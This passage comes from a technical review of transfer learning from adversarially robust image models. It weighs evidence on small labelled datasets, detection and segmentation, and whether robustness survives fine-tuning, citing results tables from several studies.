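The share of errors that the robust model removes also rises and then falls as the number of labelled images grows. On SVHN it is 19% with 100 images, 45% with 6,400 and 15% with the full dataset. On CIFAR-10 it is 7%, 29% and 11%. So the choice of pretrained model matters less with the full datasets, and the small leads there are not just a result of both models approaching 100% accuracy.

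On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the robust model needs fewer labelled images to match the standard model's accuracy. On SVHN, the robust model with 400 images (62.0%) is about as accurate as the standard model with 1,600 (62.1%). On CIFAR-10, the robust model needs 1,600 images to match the standard model with 3,200.

Whether a large perturbation budget helps transfer can depend on the number of labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ model with a budget of 8/255 outperforms the standard model with up to 6,400 images but trails it with 12,800 or more.

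The models trained on small subsets also had much less training. With batches of 128 and 100 passes through the data, a run on 100 images updates the weights 100 times. A run on the full SVHN dataset, with 150 passes, updates them about 86,000 times. A model that learns quickly will therefore look better on small subsets even if it doesn't need fewer images. The short training may also explain some of the very low scores for the randomly initialised networks. On SVHN, these networks score between 19% and 20% with up to 1,600 images, about what a network would score by answering "1", the most common digit, for every picture.

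### When training from scratch wins

The randomly initialised network beats both the standard and the robust model on four of the six full datasets, the exceptions being CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Pretraining can in principle do lasting harm. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) reports that small pretrained language models failed to match models trained from scratch even with far more fine-tuning data than they should have needed, as if their weights could no longer adapt to new data.

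A simpler explanation is that the randomly initialised networks could adjust every layer, while most layers of the pretrained ones stayed frozen. When Terzi and colleagues retrained an entire robust ResNet-50 with the same budget, it reached 96.9% on SVHN and 87.3% on CIFAR-100, beating the networks trained from scratch in the table. Training from scratch was still slightly better only on MNIST, at 99.7% against 99.5%. The studies used different settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the pretrained networks did worse because their layers were frozen rather than because they were pretrained.

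### Learning speed and the number of retrained blocks

Robust models also learned faster. With 3,200 images and three retrained blocks, the robust model was ahead on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 passes through the data. Utrera and colleagues found similar results with 800 and 12,800 images. The advantage was largest on SVHN and KMNIST.

For every source model, retraining one or three blocks worked better than retraining none or nine. This makes sense when images are scarce. The features can't adapt to the new images if no blocks are retrained, but if nine are, more than half the network has to learn from a small dataset and may lose useful features from ImageNet. CIFAR needed fewer retrained blocks than the other target datasets.

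But retraining only one to three blocks is probably not the best choice in general. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, the robust model with three retrained blocks scored 79.2%, eight points below the fully retrained one from Terzi and colleagues. Full retraining also did better for the standard models, by seven points. Retraining few blocks may have worked best for Utrera and colleagues because they started every run at a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate Terzi and colleagues used. Large steps can quickly overwrite pretrained weights when many layers are free to change.

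Using a single learning rate is also a problem for the comparison between robust and standard models, because a rate that suits one may slow down the other's training. Salman and colleagues tried two rates for each model. Without a similar search, the choice of learning rate could explain some of the robust model's speed and some of its lead on small subsets.

### Retraining only the normalisation layers

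Besides retraining just the end of the network, Terzi and colleagues tried retraining more of it in two ways, again on full datasets. In the first, they also retrained the normalisation layers throughout the network. These layers rescale each channel's signal, then multiply it by one learned number and add another. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 such numbers, roughly 0.2% of its weights. In the second, they retrained the whole network.

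The table shows the robust model's accuracy minus the standard model's, in points, for ResNet-50.

| Source | Target | Final layer | All normalisation layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −5.7 | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | +8.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | +15.5 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | +15.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | +26.4 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
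| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | +13.5 | +3.9 | +1.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | +9.1 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet | Flowers | −2.3 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet | Cars | −9.7 | −6.4 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet | Indoor (scenes) | −9.8 | −3.5 | −4.8 |
| ImageNet | Dogs | −22.1 | −12.8 | −7.1 |
| ImageNet | Birds | −17.7 | +4.9 | −12.8 |
| ImageNet | Aircraft | −2.9 | +0.1 | −4.2 |

On the small-image targets, retraining the normalisation layers closes most of the gap between the standard and robust models. From ImageNet to SVHN, the standard model's accuracy rises from 50.5% to 91.3%, and the robust model's from 76.9% to 92.2%. The standard network's filters were evidently good enough to recognise house numbers once their outputs were rescaled. A user who wants to keep most of a network frozen could therefore retrain the normalisation layers of a standard model and get nearly all of the benefit of a robust one,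 at least on small images like these.

Results on the larger photographs are less consistent. Full retraining narrows the robust model's deficit on five of the six datasets but widens it on Aircraft. Some of these runs look badly tuned. On Birds, retraining the normalisation layers cuts the standard model's accuracy from 53.6% to 24.0%, so the robust model's 4.9-point lead in that setting means little. On Aircraft, the fully retrained standard model scores 71.3%, while the best one from Salman and colleagues reached 86.2%.

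The main limit of the results on small subsets is that Utrera and colleagues tested only small images, mostly of simple subjects. On sharp photographs of birds or dogs, a robust model with the same budget already does worse than a standard model. Having few labelled images would probably widen that gap, since the network would have fewer examples from which to relearn the details it learned to ignore.

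### Few-shot tests

Ramalho and colleagues tested few-shot classification, in which each class has only a handful of labelled images. They kept the features frozen and compared several ways of using them. With up to five images per class, the best methods did not train a new layer. One of them averages the features of each class's images and assigns a new image to the class with the most similar average. With ten or more images per class, logistic regression did better.

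The robust networks' lead on digits in these tests agrees with the results from Utrera and colleagues. Their lead on textures is more surprising, because a robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 lost 8.6 points on textures when Salman and colleagues used the full training set. On ordinary photographs, the strongest network had been pretrained on 950 million Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. When labels are scarce and the target images are photographs, more pretraining data seems to help more than robustness.

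A more recent benchmark, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), shows the same effect of retraining in newer networks. It compares 40 pretrained networks, five of them robust, on six small datasets: Caltech-101, Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, Cars and a set of satellite images labelled by land use. Training each network with each of two objectives gives 80 configurations. Robust networks take the top three places when only the final layer is trained, and also when the whole network is trained for 5 passes through the data. After 50 passes, the best robust configuration ranks ninth.

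That ranking combines accuracy on clean images with accuracy under four kinds of perturbation, and all the fine-tuning was adversarial. This should favour robust networks, so ninth place after longer retraining counts more heavily against them. The winner was a ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet. The networks differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of robustness.

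### Medical and satellite images

Medical imaging seems like a natural use for robust models because the images look little like ImageNet photographs and are expensive to label, but the evidence so far is mostly indirect.

*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) comes closest to a low-label test with matched baselines. It trains linear classifiers on frozen features from chest X-rays, using 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. The best encoder, I-JEPA, reaches an AUROC of 0.75, 0.73 and 0.65 respectively, even though it was pretrained on natural images. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks an image with a given condition above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Additional training to resist perturbations did not reliably improve the scores with few labels, but this training came after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what adversarial pretraining on ImageNet would do.

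Robustness looks more useful when the test images differ from the training images and the network can't be retrained. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), adversarial training on the medical images themselves raised accuracy on out-of-distribution test images from 24.9% to 45.8% for one dataset and from 27.7% to 60.9% for another. A dataset of pneumonia X-rays was an exception. On satellite images, by contrast, *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (2021) found that robustness seemed unrelated to how well networks transferred to new locations. Both studies used adversarial training on the target task, so neither tests robust pretraining.

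With large medical datasets, a robust starting point may have little room to help. *Transfusion* (2019) compared ImageNet pretraining with random weights for diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs. ResNet-50 scored an AUROC of 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without. On five chest X-ray diagnoses, pretraining helped with two and hurt with three, changing scores by about a point at most.

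The missing experiment is simple. It would transfer a standard and a robust ImageNet model with the same architecture to medical or satellite images, using 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels and tuning the learning rate separately for each.

### The cost of a robust starting point

With 20 search steps per batch, each robust model that Utrera and colleagues used took roughly 21 times as much computation to train as a standard one. (Their paper puts the cost of k steps at "k orders of magnitude" more, but its reasoning supports a factor of about k.)

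Some methods of adversarial training need less compute. Shafahi and colleagues trained their robust ImageNet model with "free" adversarial training, which uses each batch several times in a row, four in their case. Each backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation, so finding the perturbation takes no extra passes. Training also goes through the dataset a quarter as many times, so it takes about the same total compute as ordinary training. But this is also the robust model that did worse than the standard one on CIFAR, and nobody has shown whether the training method was the reason.

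Most users can avoid the extra computation of adversarial training by downloading a robust model, as Utrera and colleagues did. Fine-tuning it takes no more computation than fine-tuning a standard one. Training a new robust model makes sense mainly for an organisation that will reuse it many times or needs an architecture with no released robust version.

Choosing ε is the harder problem when labels are few. Trying several downloaded models is easy, but comparing them requires validation images. Setting aside 20 of 100 labelled images gives a standard error of about 11 points when accuracy is near 50%, which is larger than most accuracy differences between values of ε. Cross-validation, which holds out different images in turn, reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With so few labels, the sharpness of the target images is probably a better guide to ε than the validation score.

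## Object detection and segmentation

In the tasks so far, the network assigns one label to a whole picture. An object detector has to put a box around every object in the picture and classify it. Segmentation replaces the boxes with exact outlines. Salman and colleagues report that robust models are better starting points for these tasks too, but the gains are small, and the few other results don't confirm them.

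### From classifier to detector

To build a detector, researchers remove a classifier's final layer and keep the rest, called the backbone. A classifier like ResNet-50 averages its last features over the whole picture, which discards most of the information about position, so a detector uses the features from before that step. These features form a grid, called a feature map, where each cell describes one part of the picture. As Yamada and Otani explain, most detectors and segmentation networks use feature maps at several resolutions, which helps with objects of different sizes.

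The other parts of the detector turn these maps into boxes and classes. Faster R-CNN, a common design, first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN also outlines each object. These parts get no ImageNet pretraining, and they can be large. In DN-DETR, a newer detector, they have about 20 million weights, compared with about 23 million in the backbone (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023, *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*). Researchers then train the detector on pictures with labelled boxes, usually updating most of the backbone as well.

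Robust features might be a poor fit for object detection, because a good bounding box has to follow an object's edges closely and adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail. Small objects should suffer most, since they have little else to identify them. But robust features often respond to recognisable outlines, and Salman and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gunjan Aggarwal and colleagues that found adversarially trained models better at locating objects when the training data had no bounding boxes.

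### Average precision and mean IoU

Scoring a predicted box starts with its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover

Suppose a predicted 100×100-pixel box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left. It overlaps the true box by 9,000 pixels, and the two boxes together cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82. With an error of 30 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.54. For a 20×20-pixel object, an error of 10 pixels is enough to lower it to 0.33.

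A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the classes and given here on a scale from 0 to 100. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and AP75 a threshold of 0.75. The COCO dataset has about 118,000 training images and 80 classes. Its usual score averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so more precise boxes score higher. PASCAL VOC is smaller, with about 16,600 training images and 20 classes, and many papers report only AP50 for it.

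Instance segmentation outlines each object separately, so three overlapping sheep get three outlines. Its score, mask AP, is like box AP but uses the IoU of the pixels inside the outlines. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel without separating objects, so the three sheep form a single region. The usual score is mean IoU, which is the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of each class, averaged over the classes.

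### Small gains on VOC and COCO

Salman and colleagues trained detectors from standard and robust ResNet-50 backbones with Detectron2, a software library for detection and segmentation. The table compares the standard backbone with the best robust one. The ± figures are standard deviations over four runs.

| Task | Score | Standard | Best robust | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC detection | Box AP | 52.80 | 53.87 | +1.07 |
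| COCO detection | Box AP | 39.80 ± 0.08 | 40.07 ± 0.10 | +0.27 |
| COCO instance segmentation | Box AP | 40.67 ± 0.06 | 40.91 ± 0.15 | +0.24 |
| COCO instance segmentation | Mask AP | 36.92 ± 0.08 | 37.08 ± 0.10 | +0.16 |

The largest gain, 1.07 points on VOC, comes from the weakest comparison. The paper compares the best of twelve robust backbones with a single standard one and doesn't report the variation between runs. If all thirteen were equally good, chance alone would put the best robust one ahead of the standard one by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. For chance to produce an average gain of 1.07 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.66 points. This is several times the variation on COCO, although results on a smaller dataset may vary more. Chance could therefore explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

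The paper used twelve robust backbones in the VOC experiment but lists only nine ℓ2 budgets for its ResNet-50s, so it is unclear what the twelve were. The main text describes the detector as a Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid, which combines feature maps at several resolutions, but the appendix gives the VOC configuration as "R50-C4", which uses a single feature map. The appendix is probably right, because it names the exact configuration. The standard and robust backbones presumably used the same detector, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it does make the VOC and COCO gains harder to compare. The larger gain on VOC could come from the smaller training set, the different detector or the larger number of robust backbones to choose from.

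On COCO, Salman and colleagues did not have the resources to fully train a detector from every backbone, so they first trained one from each on a short schedule of about 12 passes through the data. They then trained detectors for about 37 passes from the standard backbone and the three robust backbones with the highest box AP. This procedure favours the robust side, because they selected the best of several robust backbones but had only one standard backbone.

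The COCO gains are still larger than the variation between runs. For detection, the gain is 0.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.06. But as in the classification experiments, the runs seem to have repeated only the transfer step, so they don't show how much the result would change with another standard ResNet-50.

The choice of standard network seems to matter. Detectron2's baseline starts from the original release of ResNet-50, which differs slightly from the version that Salman and colleagues used. On COCO detection, this baseline scores 0.07 points higher than their best robust backbone and about 0.34 points higher than their standard one. Switching between the two standard networks therefore makes a bigger difference than switching from their standard network to a robust one, perhaps partly because Detectron2's developers tuned its settings for the original network. Salman and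 colleagues report that their best robust backbones beat Detectron2's baselines on the other tasks.

The experiments also used default settings throughout, including the default learning rate, and these may suit some backbones better than others.

### Other studies with ordinary retraining

The best independent evidence comes from Yamada and Otani, who used some of the same robust backbones and found that clean performance dropped with larger budgets. They tested detection and instance segmentation on COCO, and semantic segmentation on ADE20K, which has about 20,000 training images and 150 classes. For the COCO tasks, they searched for the learning rate instead of using the default.

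The accuracy view predicts this drop, since ImageNet accuracy falls too. Yamada and Otani cite earlier studies in which more accurate ImageNet networks transferred better to detection and segmentation. Their comparison of budgets counts against using a large one, but it starts at 0.1 and doesn't include a standard model, so it can't rule out a small gain from a small budget.

Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) compared robust and standard backbones directly in *FROD* and found that the robust one did worse. They trained RetinaNet, a single-stage object detector, on VOC with ordinary images. They retrained three of the four groups of layers in the ResNet-50 backbone and kept its normalisation layers frozen. AP50 was 5.2 points lower with the robust backbone (59.6) than with the standard one (64.8).

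Frozen normalisation layers may be part of the reason. Awais and colleagues note that most detectors freeze these layers, and in their tests, letting them update raised a robust backbone's AP50 from 64.1 to 67.1. In classification, Terzi and colleagues found that retraining the normalisation layers removed most of the difference between robust and standard models on small images.

However, the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. An ordinarily trained RetinaNet has an AP50 of 75.2 in the main comparison but 64.8 in the backbone test, so the robust backbone's 67.1 could be a gain of about 2 points or a loss of about 8. The paper also reports that retraining more of the backbone raises clean accuracy, yet the robust backbone scored 59.6 with three groups retrained and 64.1 in the later test, which apparently retrained at most one. The result suggests that robust backbones can do worse, but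 the size of the loss is unreliable.

Only one study supports the claim that robust pretraining improves object detection and instance segmentation on clean images. There is no comparable evidence for semantic segmentation. There also seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that compares standard and robust versions of a modern backbone on these tasks with ordinary retraining. A standard backbone is the better starting point for anyone who mainly wants accuracy on clean images. If time allows, a robust backbone trained with a small perturbation budget is also worth trying, with the learning rate tuned separately for each backbone.

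A better test would repeat the ImageNet training at each budget, including zero, and report AP75 and AP for small objects, where any harm from losing fine detail should be clearest.

### Adversarial training of the detector itself

Most research on robust backbones for detection aims to make the detector resist attacks, so researchers also use adversarial training on the detection data. This usually lowers accuracy on clean images whichever backbone they use. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether robust features transfer better.

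Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect by training three kinds of detector on COCO, all with ResNet-50 backbones. They took the robust backbone from Salman and colleagues. The table shows AP on clean images.

| Detector | Standard backbone, ordinary training | Standard backbone, adversarial training | Robust backbone, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.5 | 24.4 | 29.9 |
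| FCOS | 41.9 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| DN-DETR | 41.4 | 28.4 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training lowers a detector's score by 13 to 19 points when the backbone is standard. Using a robust backbone recovers 3 to 8 of those points, probably because it has already learned to handle perturbed images from a much larger dataset, but the detectors still score about 10 points below ordinary ones. The experiments don't include a robust backbone with ordinary training, which would show whether robust backbones transfer better on clean images.

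In object detection, the learning rate matters about as much as the backbone. Li and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN detectors on VOC, starting from either standard or robust ImageNet backbones. With SGD, the robust backbone raised clean AP50 from 44.6 to 64.7. With AdamW, it raised AP50 only from 48.4 to 54.2, but cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth raised AP50 to 69.7. Comparing backbones with a single untuned setting is therefore risky, although ordinary training may be less sensitive.

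The detailed COCO scores partly test the worry about edges. With Faster R-CNN, AP75 is 71% of AP50 after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it is 62% with a standard backbone and 64% with a robust one. The other two detectors show the same pattern. Adversarial training of the detector thus seems to hurt precise placement more than rough detection, and the robust backbone seems to do no further harm. This is weak evidence about edges because a less accurate detector may lose more at strict thresholds for other reasons.

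The benefit of the robust backbone also depends on object size. For Faster R-CNN, the robust backbone adds 1.9 points on small objects, 6.1 on medium and 8.8 on large. The other two detectors also gain least on small objects, as we would expect if robust features lack fine detail. But scores on small objects are low to begin with, and DN-DETR's proportional gain is larger on small objects than on large ones.

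A stronger robust backbone reduces the loss in AP. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which has a similar number of weights, raises the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN's AP from 29.9 to 34.3. That is still 6 points below the ordinary detector with a standard ResNet-50.

For semantic segmentation, *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) similarly starts from robust ImageNet backbones and then trains the segmentation network adversarially. According to the paper, most modern segmentation work starts from standard backbones.

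Training on adversarial images doesn't always lower a detector's clean accuracy. Xiangning Chen, Cihang Xie and colleagues used them as data augmentation for EfficientDet detectors, according to an abstract reproduced by Wizwand. For each image, their method uses the stronger of two attacks, one aimed at the object's class and the other at its location. This raised AP on COCO by 1.1 points, about four times the gain Salman and colleagues got there by changing the backbone. The improvement came from how the detector was trained, so it doesn't show that a robust backbone would help.

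## Whether robustness itself survives transfer

A robust model could help on a new task by classifying ordinary target images more accurately or by continuing to resist attacks on those images. Robust accuracy measures this resistance as the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a budget ε. The attacks here use the same gradient search as adversarial training, usually with 10 or 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget. How much robust accuracy survives depends mostly on how much of the network the transfer changes.

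### Why frozen features can stay robust

In fixed-feature transfer, an attack can change the class scores only by changing the features that the frozen network computes. The weights of the new linear layer limit how much a change in the features can change the scores. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) derive two bounds from this in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*.

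One bound applies to a single image. Let g(x) be the features, W_y the final-layer weights for the predicted class y, and f_y = W_y·g(x) its score. If an attack moves the features by Δ, the lead of class y over class j changes by (W_y − W_j)·Δ, which is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂. The prediction therefore can't change if

max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

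Suppose there are two features and two classes, with weights (3, 0) and (0, 4). An image with features (4, 1) scores 12 for the first class and 4 for the second, a lead of 8. The weights differ by (3, −4), which has length 5, so an attacker has to move the features by at least 8/5 = 1.6 to change the prediction. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to hold if no perturbation within the budget moves the features by more than 1, but not if some perturbation can move them by 10.

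The other bound covers the average loss over a dataset:

loss under attack − clean loss ≤ 2 · L(W) · A

Here the loss is cross-entropy, L(W) is the length of the longest row of final-layer weights, and A is the furthest an attack can move an image's features, averaged over the images. For a robust CIFAR-100 network with a new final layer for CIFAR-10, A was 0.98 and L(W) was 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most 8.6, but it rose by only 0.74. The single-image bound is also conservative. It guaranteed that 13.4% of the test images would resist the attack, and all of them did, but 42.2% resisted it in total.

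A doesn't depend on labels, so a user can calculate it before training the new layer. It also shows that freezing the features does not always preserve robustness, because features that are stable on source images may be unstable on target images. For a robust ImageNet network, A was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on photographs of natural scenes and city streets, 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images. With frozen features and an attack budget of only 1/255, robust accuracy on the three targets was 85%, 16% and 0%, although clean accuracy was at least 87% on all three.

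Enlarging the images seems to be part of the problem. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128×128 instead of 256×256, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. With frozen features, robust models also show their largest gains in clean accuracy on CIFAR, so those gains don't seem to require much robustness on the target images.

### What retraining does

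Shafahi and colleagues divided robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into 17 blocks each, then reset the last few blocks and retrained them on unaltered images from the same dataset, so the task did not change. Before retraining, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. Retraining only the last normalisation and linear layers raised it slightly, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. The robustness evidently depended on the earlier layers, and ordinary training did nothing to preserve it.

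The same thing often happens when the task changes. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a Swin transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. The table combines its results with those of Nern and colleagues. Every source model is robust, and all training on the target task is ordinary.

| Study | Source → target | Attack budget | Final layer only: clean / robust | Whole network: clean / robust |
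|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.3% / 21.9% | 98.7% / 0.9% |
| Hua and colleagues | ImageNet → Caltech-256 | 8/255 | 85.0% / 47.1% | 87.9% / 0.2% |
| Nern and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| Nern and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → scenes | 8/255 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| Nern and colleagues | CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% |
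| Nern and colleagues | ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| Nern and colleagues | ImageNet → scenes | 1/255 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |
| Nern and colleagues | ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |

Full retraining improves clean accuracy in every row. At 8/255, it also removes nearly all robustness in four of the five rows. At 1/255, a much weaker attack, the fully retrained networks are at least as robust as the frozen ones, though on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST the frozen features were so unstable that retraining could easily improve on them. Nern and colleagues did not retrain a standard ImageNet model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining robustness comes from the robust source model.

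These results help explain the gains in clean accuracy. The fully retrained Swin classifies 98.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but fewer than 1% under attack, so a network can be accurate without being robust at that budget. Salman and colleagues found that after full retraining, a robustly pretrained ResNet-50 was about a percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a standard one. If their network had also lost its robustness by then, the gain must have come from its starting weights rather than from robustness in the final network.

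That is the most likely reading, but it combines two studies of different networks. Salman and colleagues reported only clean accuracy after transfer, and Hua and colleagues did not report the clean accuracy of a standard Swin retrained in the ordinary way. Measuring clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in the same retrained networks, at several attack budgets, would settle whether this reading is right. It would not show whether regularization, tolerance of blur or some other property of the starting weights helped.

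### Penalising drift from the robust features

Shafahi and colleagues proposed a way to retrain all the layers while keeping some robustness. They add a penalty for moving the features away from those of the robust source model:

minimise over θ and w: L(θ, w) + λ · ‖z(x, θ) − z₀(x)‖₂

Here w is the new final layer, z(x, θ) are the current features of a target image, z₀(x) are the source model's features for the same image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers train only the final layer for the first half of training, then the whole network. The source features never change, so they compute and store them once. The table shows results for transferring a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255.

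| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| All layers, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| All layers, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| All layers, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| All layers, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| All layers, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |

With the penalty at λ = 0.005, clean accuracy is 7 points higher than with frozen features, and robust accuracy is almost the same. The penalty's true benefit may be slightly different, because the runs with a penalty did not use data augmentation and the frozen run did. The penalty also compares features only on unaltered images, so it does not directly require them to stay stable under attack.

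The method takes little compute, but it doesn't match adversarial training on the target task. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from the start reached 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy. Transfer compares better when labels are scarce. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, a new final layer on frozen robust ImageNet features beat adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy.

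### Noise, blur and weather

Yamada and Otani asked a related question about ordinary image corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, rather than adversarial attacks on the target images. For each network, they measured the share of its score on clean images that was lost under corruption, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. They compared a standard ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained with data augmentation to resist corruption, and a small Swin transformer with no such training.

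With frozen backbones, corruptions lowered the standard ResNet-50's score by about 30% in both object detection and semantic segmentation, on a simple average of the four corruption groups. The better of the two corruption-trained networks lost about 18% in both tasks, while the ordinary Swin lost about 21% in detection and 17% in segmentation. After full retraining, the corruption-trained networks still did better than the standard ResNet-50 on these tasks, but the Swin lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of corruption training disappeared, and the standard ResNet-50 held up best.

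Yamada and Otani suggest that retraining can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. This is plausible, but they didn't isolate the effect of architecture, because they trained the Swin and ResNet models on the target tasks with different settings. They also tested only these two families of networks.

Yamada and Otani then fully retrained four of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s from Salman and colleagues. The model trained at ε = 0.1 lost the smallest share of its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, but the largest share after transfer to detection and segmentation. They conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness transfer. But the models trained at larger ε, which are more resistant to attacks, lost a smaller share on the new tasks. The comparison didn't include a standard model, so it can't show whether adversarial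 pretraining helped overall.

### Adversarial training on the target task

If the final network has to resist attacks, the usual approach is to use adversarial training on the target task as well. A robust starting point clearly helps here. Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a standard and a robust Swin and attacked them with a budget of 8/255:

| Start | Layers trained | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Caltech-256: clean / robust |
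|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Final layer | 42.1% / 1.6% | 25.9% / 0.6% |
| Standard | All | 87.5% / 51.8% | 62.7% / 34.8% |
| Robust | Final layer | 84.2% / 37.3% | 81.8% / 54.5% |
| Robust | All | 93.0% / 59.1% | 77.4% / 49.1% |

Adversarially training only the final layer doesn't make a standard pretrained model robust, because a linear layer can't stabilise the features beneath it. With a robust pretrained model, this method gives higher clean and robust accuracy on Caltech-256 than adversarially fine-tuning the whole network. Most of that robustness comes from the pretrained model, since ordinary training of the final layer already gave 47.1% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whose images look less like ImageNet photographs, the other layers need to adapt too.

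Pretraining on more data did not make up for the lack of adversarial pretraining. After full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a CLIP vision transformer reached 37.2% clean and 5.3% robust accuracy, compared with 71.0% and 36.7% for one adversarially pretrained on ImageNet alone.

Hua and colleagues then combined the two approaches by adversarially training the final layer first, then adversarially fine-tuning the whole network from that starting point. Compared with starting from a random final layer, this raised average clean accuracy across five datasets from 76.3% to 84.0% and robust accuracy from 40.0% to 46.3%. Much of the gain comes from Stanford Dogs, whose photographs are all from ImageNet. Training the final layer alone had already reached 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy on that dataset, and the second stage added almost nothing. Without Dogs, clean and robust accuracy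 each rise by about 3 points on average.

Adversarial fine-tuning has also become faster. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares fine-tuning with a single-step attack to fine-tuning with the usual multi-step attack. The single-step attack cuts training time to a quarter and lowers robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Single-step training often breaks down when a network starts from random weights, but it was much more stable when starting from pretrained weights.

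The rankings in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* suggest that starting from a robust model may matter less when fine-tuning is longer and the standard pretrained models are stronger. The benchmark tuned the training settings for each configuration, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the result.

### Avoiding adversarial training on each new task

Several recent methods are designed to make models robust on new tasks without repeating adversarial training for each one. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to each CIFAR-10 image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) and train a small classifier on the resulting features. One linear classifier reached 72% accuracy on clean images and 49% under a 20-step attack. For comparison, they cite three networks with adversarial pretraining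 and ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 79% to 87% on clean images but only 3% to 18% under attack.

The robustness of the diffusion features is doubtful, however. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the accuracy of the linear classifiers fell to 4% or 5%. Classifiers with an attention layer did much better, and the best scored 56%. But the same classifier scored only 44% under APGD, which AutoAttack includes. A set of attacks can't be weaker than one of its members on the same images, so the two scores must come from different images or settings, or random noise must have affected them.

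Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, consider a weaker attacker who knows the public pretrained network but not the task it will be used for. They cite an earlier defence that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own method combines two adversarially fine-tuned networks with a third trained only on clean target images, and relies on whichever is more confident. With networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 (93.3% to 93.6%) but rose from 66.4% to 94.6% on house numbers. The larger gain probably came from training the third network on house numbers, so the clean gains are not evidence that robust features transfer better.

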